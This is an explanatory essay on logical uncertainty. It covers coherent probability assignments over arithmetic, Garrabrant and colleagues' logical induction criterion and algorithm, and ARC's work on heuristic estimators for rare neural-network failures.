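Suppose a program could compute a coherent P to any desired accuracy. We could then build a sorter that takes a sentence, computes the sentence's probability to within 0.1, and answers "yes" if the result is above one half and "no" otherwise. The sorter always halts, and it answers yes to every theorem of PA and no to every sentence that PA refutes. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "the sorter answers no to D".

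If the sorter answers no to D, a transcript of its run proves that it does, so PA proves D. But the sorter answers yes to every theorem of PA. If it answers yes, the transcript proves that it does not answer no, so PA refutes D. But the sorter answers no to every sentence PA refutes. Both cases are impossible if PA is consistent, so no such sorter exists, and neither does a computable coherent assignment.

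Demski and Garrabrant conclude that we must choose between an assignment that no program can compute and one that is inconsistent with the theory. The second option looks better, since the aim was to describe a reasoner that does not know everything, but it is difficult to say which inconsistencies are acceptable.

### Hacking and Garber

Philosophers took up this question well before alignment researchers did. In 1967, Ian Hacking answered Savage by redefining possibility so that a state of affairs is possible for a person if the person does not know that it fails to hold. Someone who knows p and knows that p implies q may not have put the two together, and not-q then remains possible for that person. The digit of π can therefore have probability one tenth until somebody computes it. It can also have probability nine tenths, because Hacking's account gives no rule for choosing the number.

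Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal grew out of a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explained it. The anomaly seemed to support the theory, but learning of it could not have raised the theory's probability in 1915, because physicists already knew about it. Garber answered that physicists had instead learned that the theory implies the anomaly.

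A logically omniscient reasoner would have known this already. Garber therefore added a new basic sentence, "A implies B", for each pair of sentences A and B, and let the reasoner be unsure of it. He required only that a reasoner certain of both A and "A implies B" also be certain of B. Garber proved that such probability assignments exist, but his requirement does little to determine what "implies" means. His reasoner also knows every truth of propositional logic. A program can check these truths in principle, but it may take exponentially long.

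### Demski, Hutter and Christiano

Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) first considers encoding the accepted sentences as bits and giving them to a general-purpose predictor of bit sequences. This obvious approach fails because the predictor does not interpret the bits as sentences, so it continues to give some probability to the negation of a sentence that has already been accepted.

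Demski's alternative, which Jeremy Hahn describes in notes for a workshop, builds a theory at random. It first picks a sentence with probability proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length, so each extra symbol halves the chance. It then keeps picking sentences in the same way indefinitely, skipping any that contradict the earlier picks or follow from them. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the resulting theory implies it. If the procedure starts from PA's axioms, the assignment is coherent, and every sentence consistent with PA gets a nonzero probability because it could be picked first.

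No program can determine in general whether a new sentence contradicts the earlier ones, but it can keep the sentence until it finds a contradiction and then correct its estimates. The estimates of each sentence's probability converge to the right value, so the assignment is computable in the limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues object that convergence doesn't constrain the estimates at any particular stage. A program could give "the 10³⁰th digit is 7" any probability, such as 0.9, until it computed the digit, and then switch to 0 or 1. Its estimates would still converge to a coherent assignment, but they would be useless before the digit was computed, which is the only time anyone needs them.

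In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and colleagues added the requirements that the probabilities fit what the reasoner already knows and that evidence can confirm general laws. Gaifman's condition makes such confirmation possible. Suppose the law "every number has property ψ" starts with a probability above 0. Once the first n numbers are known to have ψ, the law's probability becomes P(every number has ψ) divided by P(the first n numbers have ψ). By Gaifman's condition, the denominator falls towards the numerator as n grows, so the law's probability rises towards 1.

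Hutter and colleagues proved that assignments meeting all their criteria exist. But Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no program can approximate such an assignment, even in the limit. They found that if the probability a program assigns to each true statement of the form "for all x" converges to 1, then under some plausible conditions the program ends up assigning very low probability to some true statements of the form "for every x there is a y".

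Paul Christiano aimed for an algorithm that could run in a reasonable time. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), which announced his paper, the main technical difficulty was relaxing logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner while still allowing useful inferences. Christiano's algorithm enforces the probability laws among a limited set of sentences and otherwise stays as noncommittal as it can, especially about simple sentences. It avoids omniscience because a contradiction that involves sentences outside the set has no effect. Soares and Fallenstein judged neither Christiano's proposal nor Demski's fully satisfactory, partly because nobody yet knew which properties were desirable or achievable.

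In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed one such property, so that a program's estimates would reflect patterns among sentences before it could find the proofs. Suppose a fast program lists groups of three sentences, and PA proves that exactly one sentence in each group is true, however long the proofs are. The property requires that the estimates for the nth group, made at stage n, add up to a total that approaches 1 as n grows. It follows that if a fast program lists only theorems, the estimates for those theorems approach 1, even if the proofs lengthen too quickly for the estimating program to find them in time.

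Garrabrant and colleagues modified Demski's procedure to draw random programs that output sentences, instead of drawing single sentences, and the resulting algorithm meets this standard. For the digits of π, the standard requires the estimates for the ten possible values of the 10ⁿth digit to add up to nearly 1 when n is large, but it does not require each estimate to be near one tenth.

### When the order of proofs decides the beliefs

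A natural way to use a computable but imperfect assignment is to condition on each theorem as someone proves it, removing the possibilities that the theorem rules out. Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that the resulting beliefs need not settle down. Someone who chooses which theorems the reasoner sees can push the probability of an undecided sentence up or down at will, without stating a falsehood.

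The simplest version of the argument is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant. Suppose P is computable, obeys the laws of propositional logic and gives no theorem probability 0. Let x be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

1. Some theorem t has P(t | x) ≤ ½. Otherwise, "is P(t | x) above one half?" would work as a sorter, and no sorter exists.
2. Since t is a theorem, so is x → t. Show the reasoner a proof of x → t.
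3. Before the update, x had probability P(x). Only the part of it in which t also holds survives, which is at most half.
4. The whole probability of ¬x survives, because x → t is automatically true when x is false.
5. The odds of x have therefore fallen by at least half.

Suppose x starts at probability ½ and each new theorem halves its odds. Its probability falls to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9, and after ten theorems it is below one in a thousand. Applying the same method to ¬x raises it again. The reasoner does not notice that the theorems are irrelevant to x, because it does not yet know that t is true whether or not x is. Demski compares this to how someone may become less confident in the axiom of choice after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, by which a ball can be cut up and reassembled into two balls of the same size as the original.

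Demski proved a similar result for reasoners that condition on "PA proves t" instead of on t itself. In both versions the reasoner can be badly wrong about a sentence that someone later proves. Demski worried mainly that a reasoner might mislead itself in this way by its own choice of what to prove next, without any adversary.

A colleague at MIRI suggested that the reasoner was ignoring the source of its information. If someone hands you only red balls from a pit, your conclusion should depend on whether they are picking at random. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* sketches an argument that manipulation remains fairly easy, which rules out some ways of using this idea.

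Sam Eisenstat then found a version that works, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It again draws sentences at random, but rejects only those that contradict earlier ones by propositional logic. The order of the draws now represents the order in which theorems arrive. When the reasoner sees a proof of t, it conditions on a statement such as "t is the fifth sentence to arrive" rather than on t alone.

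Let μ(x) be the chance of drawing x on a single draw. As long as x is undecided, either x or ¬x could be the next sentence to arrive, so the probability of x is always at least μ(x) and at most 1 − μ(¬x). If every theorem of PA eventually arrives, the beliefs converge to the same coherent assignment regardless of the order of arrival.

These limits are weak for most sentences. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out that the values of μ add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a value above any given level. For instance, at most 99 sentences can have a value above 0.01. For nearly all the others, the guarantee still allows the probability to swing from below 1% to above 99%.

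### The limits found in 2026

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a system of inductive logic whose language could express scientific hypotheses and whose probabilities people could actually use. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines how far these aims conflict when the language includes arithmetic.

They first prove that if P is coherent with respect to PA and satisfies Gaifman's condition, then P(φ) is 1 for every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 for every false one. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, PA proves it for the even numbers up to any given n, so each of these finite statements has probability 1, and by Gaifman's condition the conjecture does too. If it is false, PA proves that some even number is a counterexample, so the conjecture has probability 0. Repeating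 this reasoning for sentences with more quantifiers extends the result to all sentences of arithmetic.

Gaifman's condition therefore requires more than logical omniscience, since the reasoner must also know truths that PA cannot prove. By Tarski's theorem on truth, no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, so no program can compute it. Mercier and colleagues also show that the condition follows from the common assumption that every possible world contains only objects the language has names for, such as the ordinary numbers.

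Dropping that assumption and Gaifman's condition leaves only coherence as defined above. Mercier and colleagues prove that some coherent assignments are Δ₂-definable, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right values. No coherent assignment is Σ₁- or Π₁-definable, which would mean, roughly, that a program could approach the values steadily from below or from above. If a program could approach every value from below, it would produce rising lower bounds for both P(φ) and P(¬φ). Since the two probabilities add up to 1, these would give lower and upper bounds that converge on P(φ), making P computable.

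One way to build a Δ₂ assignment is to go through all the sentences in order, adding each one to PA unless the theory so far refutes it, in which case its negation is added. Giving probability 1 to everything in the resulting theory and 0 to everything else is coherent, but a reasoner with these probabilities can never revise its beliefs. A reasoner that uses a mixture of several such theories can learn from evidence.

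Mercier and colleagues consider even these assignments useless in practice, because the program can never compute how close its current estimate is. They contrast this with statistical methods that are reliable only for large samples, where scientists usually know something about how fast the error shrinks.

The paper's main contribution is to show how much of the difficulty comes from Gaifman's condition and how much remains without it. Part of its result was already known, though it cites no work by Demski, Hutter or Christiano. Demski's 2012 assignment is coherent and computable in the limit, and *All Mathematicians are Trollable* notes that no computable assignment can be coherent with PA.

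The theorems apply only to a single assignment that respects everything PA proves. Mercier and colleagues suggest giving some probability to "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may contradict each other. The reasoner would then have to be certain of B only after learning both A and that A implies B, much as Garber proposed. Mercier and colleagues leave open how to define a computable assignment that learns logical facts in this way.

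The theorems also allow a sequence of computable assignments that are each incoherent but improve over time. *Logical Induction* (2016) takes this approach and judges the sequence by whether an efficient trader could make unlimited profits by betting against it.

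## Logical induction

*New paper* (2016), MIRI's announcement of logical induction, describes a reasoner who watches mathematicians and programmers and waits for proofs of claims such as the abc conjecture in number theory or the claim that a certain program contains a bug. The reasoner has to guess which claims are true before the proofs arrive. In *Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed a standard for guessing well, the logical induction criterion, and proved that a computable algorithm meets it.

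### Prices, traders and exploitation

The criterion starts from a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, the set for day n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Each day, the reasoner also sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every sentence, and it must buy and sell shares at that price. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of $0.75 serves as a probability of 75%.

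A trader is a program that outputs a strategy each day, stating how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. The amounts can depend on that day's prices and all earlier ones. For example, a trader might compare φ with ¬¬φ, which is true in the same cases. If φ is three cents cheaper, the trader buys 0.03 shares of φ and sells 0.03 shares of ¬¬φ.

The traders that matter are efficient, meaning that the time they take to write the strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Their trades must also be continuous in the prices. A trader can shift gradually from buying to selling as a price rises past $0.50, but it cannot jump from buying a whole share to selling one at that price.

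Suppose φ and ¬φ both cost $0.60. A trader that sells one share of each receives $1.20. Exactly one of the sentences is true, so the trader will owe $1.00 and gain $0.20, whichever it is. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat this every day and its profits would grow without limit.

Many shares take a long time to pay out, and some never do, so the definition of exploitation has to include a way to value unpaid shares. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in that day's deductive set true. A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value its shares would have if that world were real. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

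By this definition, a trader can profit from sentences that PA can neither prove nor disprove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither one alone, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive set, at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

Because of the lower limit, a trader does not count as exploiting the market if its possible losses grow without limit as well as its gains, even if it makes money on every batch of trades. This could happen if it bought 10 shares in the first batch, 100 in the next, 1,000 in the one after, and so on.

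A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This requirement is a weaker version of the one in a classic argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed that someone whose betting odds break those laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The original requirement is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows a single theorem that the bettor doesn't can construct a Dutch book. Limiting the traders' computing time gives a requirement that a program can meet. The exact limit is a matter of convenience, and a stricter one, such as time proportional to n², would allow less capable inductors that run faster.

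### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm first needs a list of all efficient traders. No program can decide in general whether another program always runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for only as many steps as the paired polynomial allows, and treats an unfinished or invalid output as a decision not to trade. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and no inefficient ones.

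Next, the algorithm caps each trader's losses. For every whole number b, it creates a version of the trader with a budget of $b. It scales down this version's trades so that it cannot lose more than $b in any plausible world, and stops them once the original trader's losses would have reached $b. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a version with a large enough budget makes the same trades as the original.

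The algorithm then adds all these versions into one trader, called the trading firm. It multiplies the trades of the kth trader's version with budget b by a weight of 1/2^(k + b), which ensures that the firm can never lose more than $2. For example, the third trader's version with a $4 budget has a weight of 1/128. If that version is $12,800 ahead, it contributes $100 to the firm, and the other versions together can lose at most $2. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too. The sum has infinitely many terms, but it can be computed because only the first n traders take part on day n, and a trader's versions with budgets above a certain size all make the same trades that day.

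The algorithm now has to find prices at which the firm cannot profit, even though the firm's trades depend on those prices. With one sentence, if the firm buys at low prices and sells at high ones, continuity guarantees a price in between at which it does neither. With many sentences, the firm's demand for each can depend on the prices of all the others, so the algorithm relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous map from a solid cube to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, leaves at least one point unmoved.

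If the firm trades m sentences, a list of their prices is a point in an m-dimensional cube. The map adjusts each price as follows:

new price = old price + number of shares the firm would buy at the old prices

The map adds the number of shares the firm buys in each sentence to that sentence's price, counting a sale as a negative purchase and replacing any result below 0 or above 1 with 0 or 1. The map is continuous, so it has a fixed point. At the fixed point, the firm can only be buying at $1 or selling at $0, since any other trade would move the price. Neither trade can make a profit in any world.

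Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist, but they may be irrational numbers, which the algorithm cannot write down exactly. By continuity, rational prices close enough to them let the firm gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The algorithm goes through the possible lists of rational prices until it finds one that meets this limit. The firm's gains over all days add up to less than $1, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

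This search makes the algorithm computable but useless in practice. To test a single list of prices for 300 sentences, the algorithm might have to check 2³⁰⁰ combinations of truth values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It would have to repeat the test for every list it tried.

### What the prices learn

The properties of logical inductors have proofs of a common form. If a market lacked the property, some efficient trader could exploit it.

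For instance, the price of each sentence converges. If a price kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60, a trader could buy one share at the low price, sell it at the high one and gain at least $0.20 every time. The argument holds whatever order the theorems arrive in, so the troll from Demski's work on mathematicians' beliefs cannot keep a price swinging forever.

The limits of the prices also form a coherent assignment. Suppose the price of a theorem settled at $0.90. Once the theorem appeared in the deductive set, a trader could buy a share every day and gain $0.10 each time. Similar trades rule out violations of the other probability laws. Demski's 2012 assignment was already coherent in the limit, so the more important results concern prices before proofs are found.

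A slow program may output 0, 1 or 2 on every input even though PA cannot prove that it always does. Let Sₙ be the statement that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. PA can prove each Sₙ by running the program, but the run may take far longer than n days. Sₙ itself can be written down quickly, and *Logical Induction* proves that in such cases the price of Sₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If the price instead fell below, say, $0.99 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share on one of those days, hold it until the proof arrived and then repeat, earning more than a cent each time. Long proofs would delay the profits, but the total would still grow without bound.

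"Logical Induction" compares this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many mathematical claims without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones he could not yet prove.

The prices also come to reflect relationships between sentences. On day n, the prices of "the program outputs 0 on input n", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" add up to nearly $1, even if nobody can yet tell which is true. If a fast program lists groups of seven sentences and PA proves that exactly three in each group are true, the prices in the nth group add up to nearly $3 on day n. Inductive coherence, the earlier standard, required this kind of agreement for groups of three with one true sentence.

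Unlike that standard, logical induction requires a remote digit of π to have a one-in-ten chance of being 7, under an assumption about π. The assumption concerns the digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that most of these digits are infeasible to compute. The assumption is that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out infinitely many of these positions where 7s are more or less common than one in ten. The price of "the nth of these digits is 7" on day n then approaches $0.10 as n grows. Once someone computes a particular digit, the price of that sentence goes to $0 or $1.

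Logical inductors are also well calibrated, with an exception. Among the sentences in a sequence that are priced at about $0.80 on the day they come up, the proportion that are true settles at about 80%, if it settles at all. It may not settle if the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a different remote digit of π determines whether each group is entirely true (if the digit is even) or entirely false (if it is odd). A price of $0.50 is reasonable for each sentence, but after a true group of a billion sentences, most of the sentences so far are true, until a larger false group reverses this. The proportion never settles, and the theorem guarantees only that it returns close to 50% infinitely often.

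A forecaster can appear calibrated by giving 80% to some near-certainties to offset bad guesses elsewhere. Logical inductors must therefore meet a stronger condition. No efficient method of choosing sentences finds a group whose prices are too high or too low on average, provided the proportion of true sentences in the group converges. This also holds for sequences like the one above if the method chooses sentences far enough apart for each to be decided before the next comes up.

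If PA can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price settles strictly between $0 and $1. If the price instead fell towards $0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but in some plausible world every share would be worth $1.

The price of "PA is consistent" therefore never converges to $1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" converges to $1. Similarly, if a program runs forever, the price of "it runs forever" may never converge to $1, but the price on day n of "it halts within f(n) steps" converges to $0. Gaifman's condition would require the prices of the general statements to converge to $1 too.

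### Prices of sentences about prices

A market is a program, so PA can express statements about its prices, and the market must price those statements too. One example is "the price of φₙ on day n is between $0.60 and $0.70". The price of this statement on day n is close to $1 if the statement is true by at least a small margin, and close to $0 if it is false by at least that margin. The margin and the price's distance from $1 or $0 both shrink as n grows.

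The diagonal lemma gives a harder case, a sentence χₙ that PA proves equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below $0.80". Traders profit by buying χₙ if the price is well below $0.80, since χₙ is then true, and by selling it if the price is well above, since χₙ is then false. The price on day n therefore converges to $0.80. It gets so close that no efficient trader can compute in time which side it is on, so relative to what the traders can compute, χₙ appears 80% likely to be true.

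The proof that no computable coherent assignment exists used a sentence of this kind. That proof required a sorter that answers yes or no, whereas a market can set its price close to the boundary. This is possible because each trader's orders must vary continuously with the price. If a trader could switch from buying one share to selling one at exactly $0.80, no price would stop it from trading.

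### Self-trust and Löb's theorem

The parent program in the dam example had no general reason to trust its child's proofs. The corresponding question for a logical inductor is how its prices today should take its later prices into account.

The market's expectation on day n of a quantity between 0 and 1 is defined as the average of that day's prices for "the quantity is above 0", "above 1/n", "above 2/n" and so on, up to "above (n − 1)/n". The first result is that today's price of a sentence is approximately today's expectation of its later price. If the later price will be either $0.90 or $0.10, and the market gives the higher one a probability of one quarter, today's price should be about 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = $0.30. Once the market has learned the pattern, today's price is not low when the expected price for tomorrow is higher.

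The self-trust theorem concerns a particular later price. Choose a threshold p, and let I measure whether the later price of φ is above p. I is 0 if the price is p or less, rises in a straight line as the price goes above p, and reaches 1 when the price is a small amount δ above p. Count φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem states that, with an error that vanishes as the days go by,

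today's expectation of (φ × I) ≥ p × today's expectation of I.

Roughly, today's price of φ, conditional on its later price being above p, should be at least p. For example, the dam's controller might price "closing the gates is safe" at $0.30 today, but its price conditional on next month's price being above $0.95 should be at least $0.95. The controller doesn't need to know what calculation would lead to the higher price, so this kind of trust fits the Vingean principle.

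We can see why the theorem holds by imagining a market that breaks it by five cents. A trader combines ordinary shares to buy a claim worth φ × I and to sell p claims worth I each. It has five cents left over. On the later day there are two main cases:

- If I is 0, both kinds of claim are worthless, and the trader keeps the five cents.
- If I is 1, the trader in effect holds one share of φ and owes p dollars. The market price of φ is now above p, so the trader sells the share, pays the debt and still has at least five cents.

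The theorem uses a sliding scale instead of a yes-or-no test so that the trader's later sale depends continuously on the price, as the rules require. When I is between 0 and 1, the trader sells that fraction of a share.

Löb's theorem does not block this because its premise is an exact implication, □φ → φ, which the self-trust theorem does not supply for any φ. When the later price is just above $0.95, the self-trust theorem allows φ to be false in about 5% of cases. Setting p to 1 would not turn the theorem into a guarantee of truth, because no price is above $1.

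Löb's proof fails if □ is replaced with "the later price is above $0.95". The proof uses a sentence ψ equivalent to □ψ → φ. If φ is ⊥, the replacement makes ψ equivalent to "the later price of ψ is not above $0.95". In Löb's proof, PA proves ψ, so it also proves □ψ, and from these it derives ⊥. The corresponding step here would go from the market having good grounds for ψ to a later price clearly above $0.95. But ψ is like χₙ, so its later price settles almost exactly at $0.95. This makes I close to 0, along with both sides of the inequality, so the self-trust theorem holds for ψ and no contradiction follows.

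The theorem would be false with a yes-or-no test in place of I. If the later price of ψ is above $0.95 by any amount, then ψ is false, so today's price for ψ, conditional on that, should be close to $0. The researchers consider this exception desirable because today's prices can reflect in advance that the market will slightly misprice a paradoxical sentence.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the work, states that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". This trust is weaker in some respects than the trust a parent program needs in its successor. It applies to later prices in the same market, not to a successor with a different design, and it concerns beliefs, while the tiling problem concerns what the successor will do. Full tiling would also need the errors to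 shrink together, but a logical inductor may learn each pattern at a different speed.

### Limits and replies

*Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that earlier writers wanted from a reasoner of this kind. The researchers designed their algorithm to have two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. The algorithm lacks three of the remaining properties: Gaifman's condition, efficiency and the ability to choose what to think about. It is unclear whether it has the last two, handling impossible suppositions and using old evidence for new theories.

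A serious limit of logical induction is that its guarantees apply only in the long run. A logical inductor would remain one if we changed its prices arbitrarily on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price on day 23 to $0. The criterion therefore does not guarantee good prices on any particular day.

The researchers' algorithm does not deliberately ruin its prices, and it eventually learns patterns faster than one sentence a day. If it learns to price the nth sentence in a sequence by day n, it also learns to price the first n² sentences by day n. But no program can calculate when this learning will have happened. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any margin, and give a day after which the price of φ must be within that margin of $1 if φ is a theorem. We could then decide whether φ is a theorem by running two searches at once:

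1. Look for a proof of φ.
2. Look for a margin, and a day after the corresponding deadline, for which the price of φ is too low.

If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If φ is not a theorem, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds. No program can decide, for every sentence, whether PA proves it, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

This result applies to every logical inductor, so a better algorithm would not avoid it. It also leaves logical inductors open to the objection that Mercier and colleagues raised against assignments that are computable only in the limit. The objection is less damaging here because the prices on a given day already reflect patterns that the market has learned, but users cannot tell which patterns those are without another way to check.

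The second limit is running time. The algorithm is slow partly because it searches blindly for prices, and the researchers say they aimed for clear theorems rather than speed. But some of the slowness is unavoidable, because a logical inductor for PA cannot run in polynomial time. If a polynomial-time program computed the prices, a trader could run it to find out whether the price of χₙ on day n is below $0.80, and so whether χₙ is true. The trader would buy the true ones for less than $0.80 and sell the false ones for at least $0.80, gaining at least $0.20 each time. It would fix its orders before seeing the market, so they would not break the continuity rule. Anyone who wants a faster inductor has to protect it against a smaller class of traders.

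"Logical Induction" places itself in the tradition of Ray Solomonoff, who described an ideal method for predicting sequences in 1964. No program can run Solomonoff's method, but it gave later researchers a precise account of good prediction. A logical inductor is computable, and in the limit it predicts at least as well as Solomonoff's method, up to a constant factor. But it has no way to concentrate on the question that matters for a decision, so an agent that needs to know within the hour whether a particular program is safe cannot direct the inductor to work on that.

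Logical inductors also do not settle what would follow from an action the agent does not take. We can define the price of φ given ψ as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. If ψ is consistent with the axioms, these conditional prices form a logical inductor for the axioms with ψ added. Early prices can still be far off. If "φ and ψ" costs $0.12 on some day and ψ costs $0.01, the ratio is 12, or 1,200%, so the definition caps the result at 100%.

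Suppose that PA proves that the agent leaves the $10 bill on the table, and let ψ be "the agent takes the ten". Once the proof is found, both ψ and "the agent takes the ten and gets $10" are false in every plausible world, so both prices should be close to $0. Prices of $0.001 and $0.0009 would give a 90% chance of getting $10 from taking the bill, while $0.001 and $0.0001 would give 10%. The criterion rules out neither pair, since both are close to the correct prices. If both prices are exactly $0, the definition sets the conditional probability of every outcome to 100%, which is no more helpful than PA's vacuous conditionals. The agent's conditional prices can still be informative until it has worked out what it will do. It can also explore by taking actions at random, but this has the problems seen in the security guard example.

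Levine's *Math for AI safety* suggests a use for logical induction in open-source games. A program facing an unfamiliar opponent could use a logical inductor's probability that the opponent cooperates, instead of searching for a proof as FairBot does. This probability changes as more theorems are proved.

Such a program would also need a rule for turning prices into choices, and an obvious rule loses FairBot's main advantage, which is that two copies are guaranteed to cooperate. Suppose that two programs use the same market, and that each cooperates if the price of the other's cooperation on an agreed day is above $0.90. If both prices are close to $1, both programs cooperate, and if both are close to $0, both defect. The prices are correct in either case, so no trader can profit from them. Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate, but the logical induction criterion does not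 determine whether these two programs do.

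## Estimates from heuristic arguments instead of proofs

A logical inductor learns to assign probabilities to sentences of one kind by seeing proofs of many similar sentences. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, instead wants to estimate a particular quantity from the facts that determine it. ARC most wants to estimate how often a neural network would do something catastrophic.

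A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts. Proofs about large networks are usually infeasible. The obvious alternative is sampling, or running the network on random inputs and counting the failures. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that we learn little about rare failures this way. If no failure turns up in a thousand samples, the true rate could be 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

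The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which knowing the structure reduces the number of samples needed. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If we know that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their rates to get a catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three rates separately takes roughly 3 million samples, while measuring the catastrophe rate directly would take about 10¹⁸.

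### Counting twin primes

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, begin with the way mathematicians estimate things they cannot prove. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but we can still estimate how many there are below a million:

1. By the prime number theorem, a number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x.
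2. We have no information yet about how "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are related, so we treat them as independent. The probability of both is then 1/(ln x)².
3. Adding this up for every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

Step 2 uses the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a connection. Here x and x + 2 are connected because they are either both odd or both even. They are both odd half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for two unrelated numbers, so the estimate doubles. Divisibility by 3 then lowers it. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but x and x + 2 do so only when x leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, which has probability 1/3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and the factors for larger primes get closer and closer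 to 1. Together, the corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32, giving about 8,250 pairs, compared with the true number of 8,169.

Nobody has proved that these are all the corrections, and missing one can make the conclusion false. For example, 2 and 3 are the only consecutive numbers that are both prime, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Yet the first argument, applied to x and x + 1, gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. That probability accounts for chance but not for a connection between the numbers that we overlooked.

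### What a heuristic estimator should do

A heuristic estimator takes a formal expression for a number and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess of the number, whereas a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof. The estimator does not look for arguments itself.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates heuristic estimation with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on through √120. With no other information, each of the 20 digits should be estimated as 4.5, which gives a total of 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. After all 20 digits have been proved, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

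Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted an estimator with six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- If we can prove that X is at least 0, we can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments we add.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
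- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties. One candidate is the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and we can prove nothing else about them. The estimates of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are then ½ each and add up to 2, although the four quantities always add up to 1.

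Another method follows probabilities through a computation. In one small circuit with three input bits, the output is 1 when exactly one of two gates is 1. Each gate is 1 with probability 3/8, so presuming independence gives 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47. But the gates share an input and usually agree, so the true probability is 0.25. An estimator by Christiano, Neyman and Xu could account for such correlations, but it often returned probabilities below 0 or above 1.

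They did not require every argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can therefore mislead an estimator, like the troll in Demski's work on mathematicians' beliefs.

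In 2024, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues added the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, its estimate before it is given the proof about √101 is 90, so its prediction of its estimate after the proof should also be 90. An estimator could satisfy this principle with a special rule for questions about its own output, so the researchers tried requiring the errors to average zero over a family of similar problems and to be uncorrelated with certain easily computed features of each problem.

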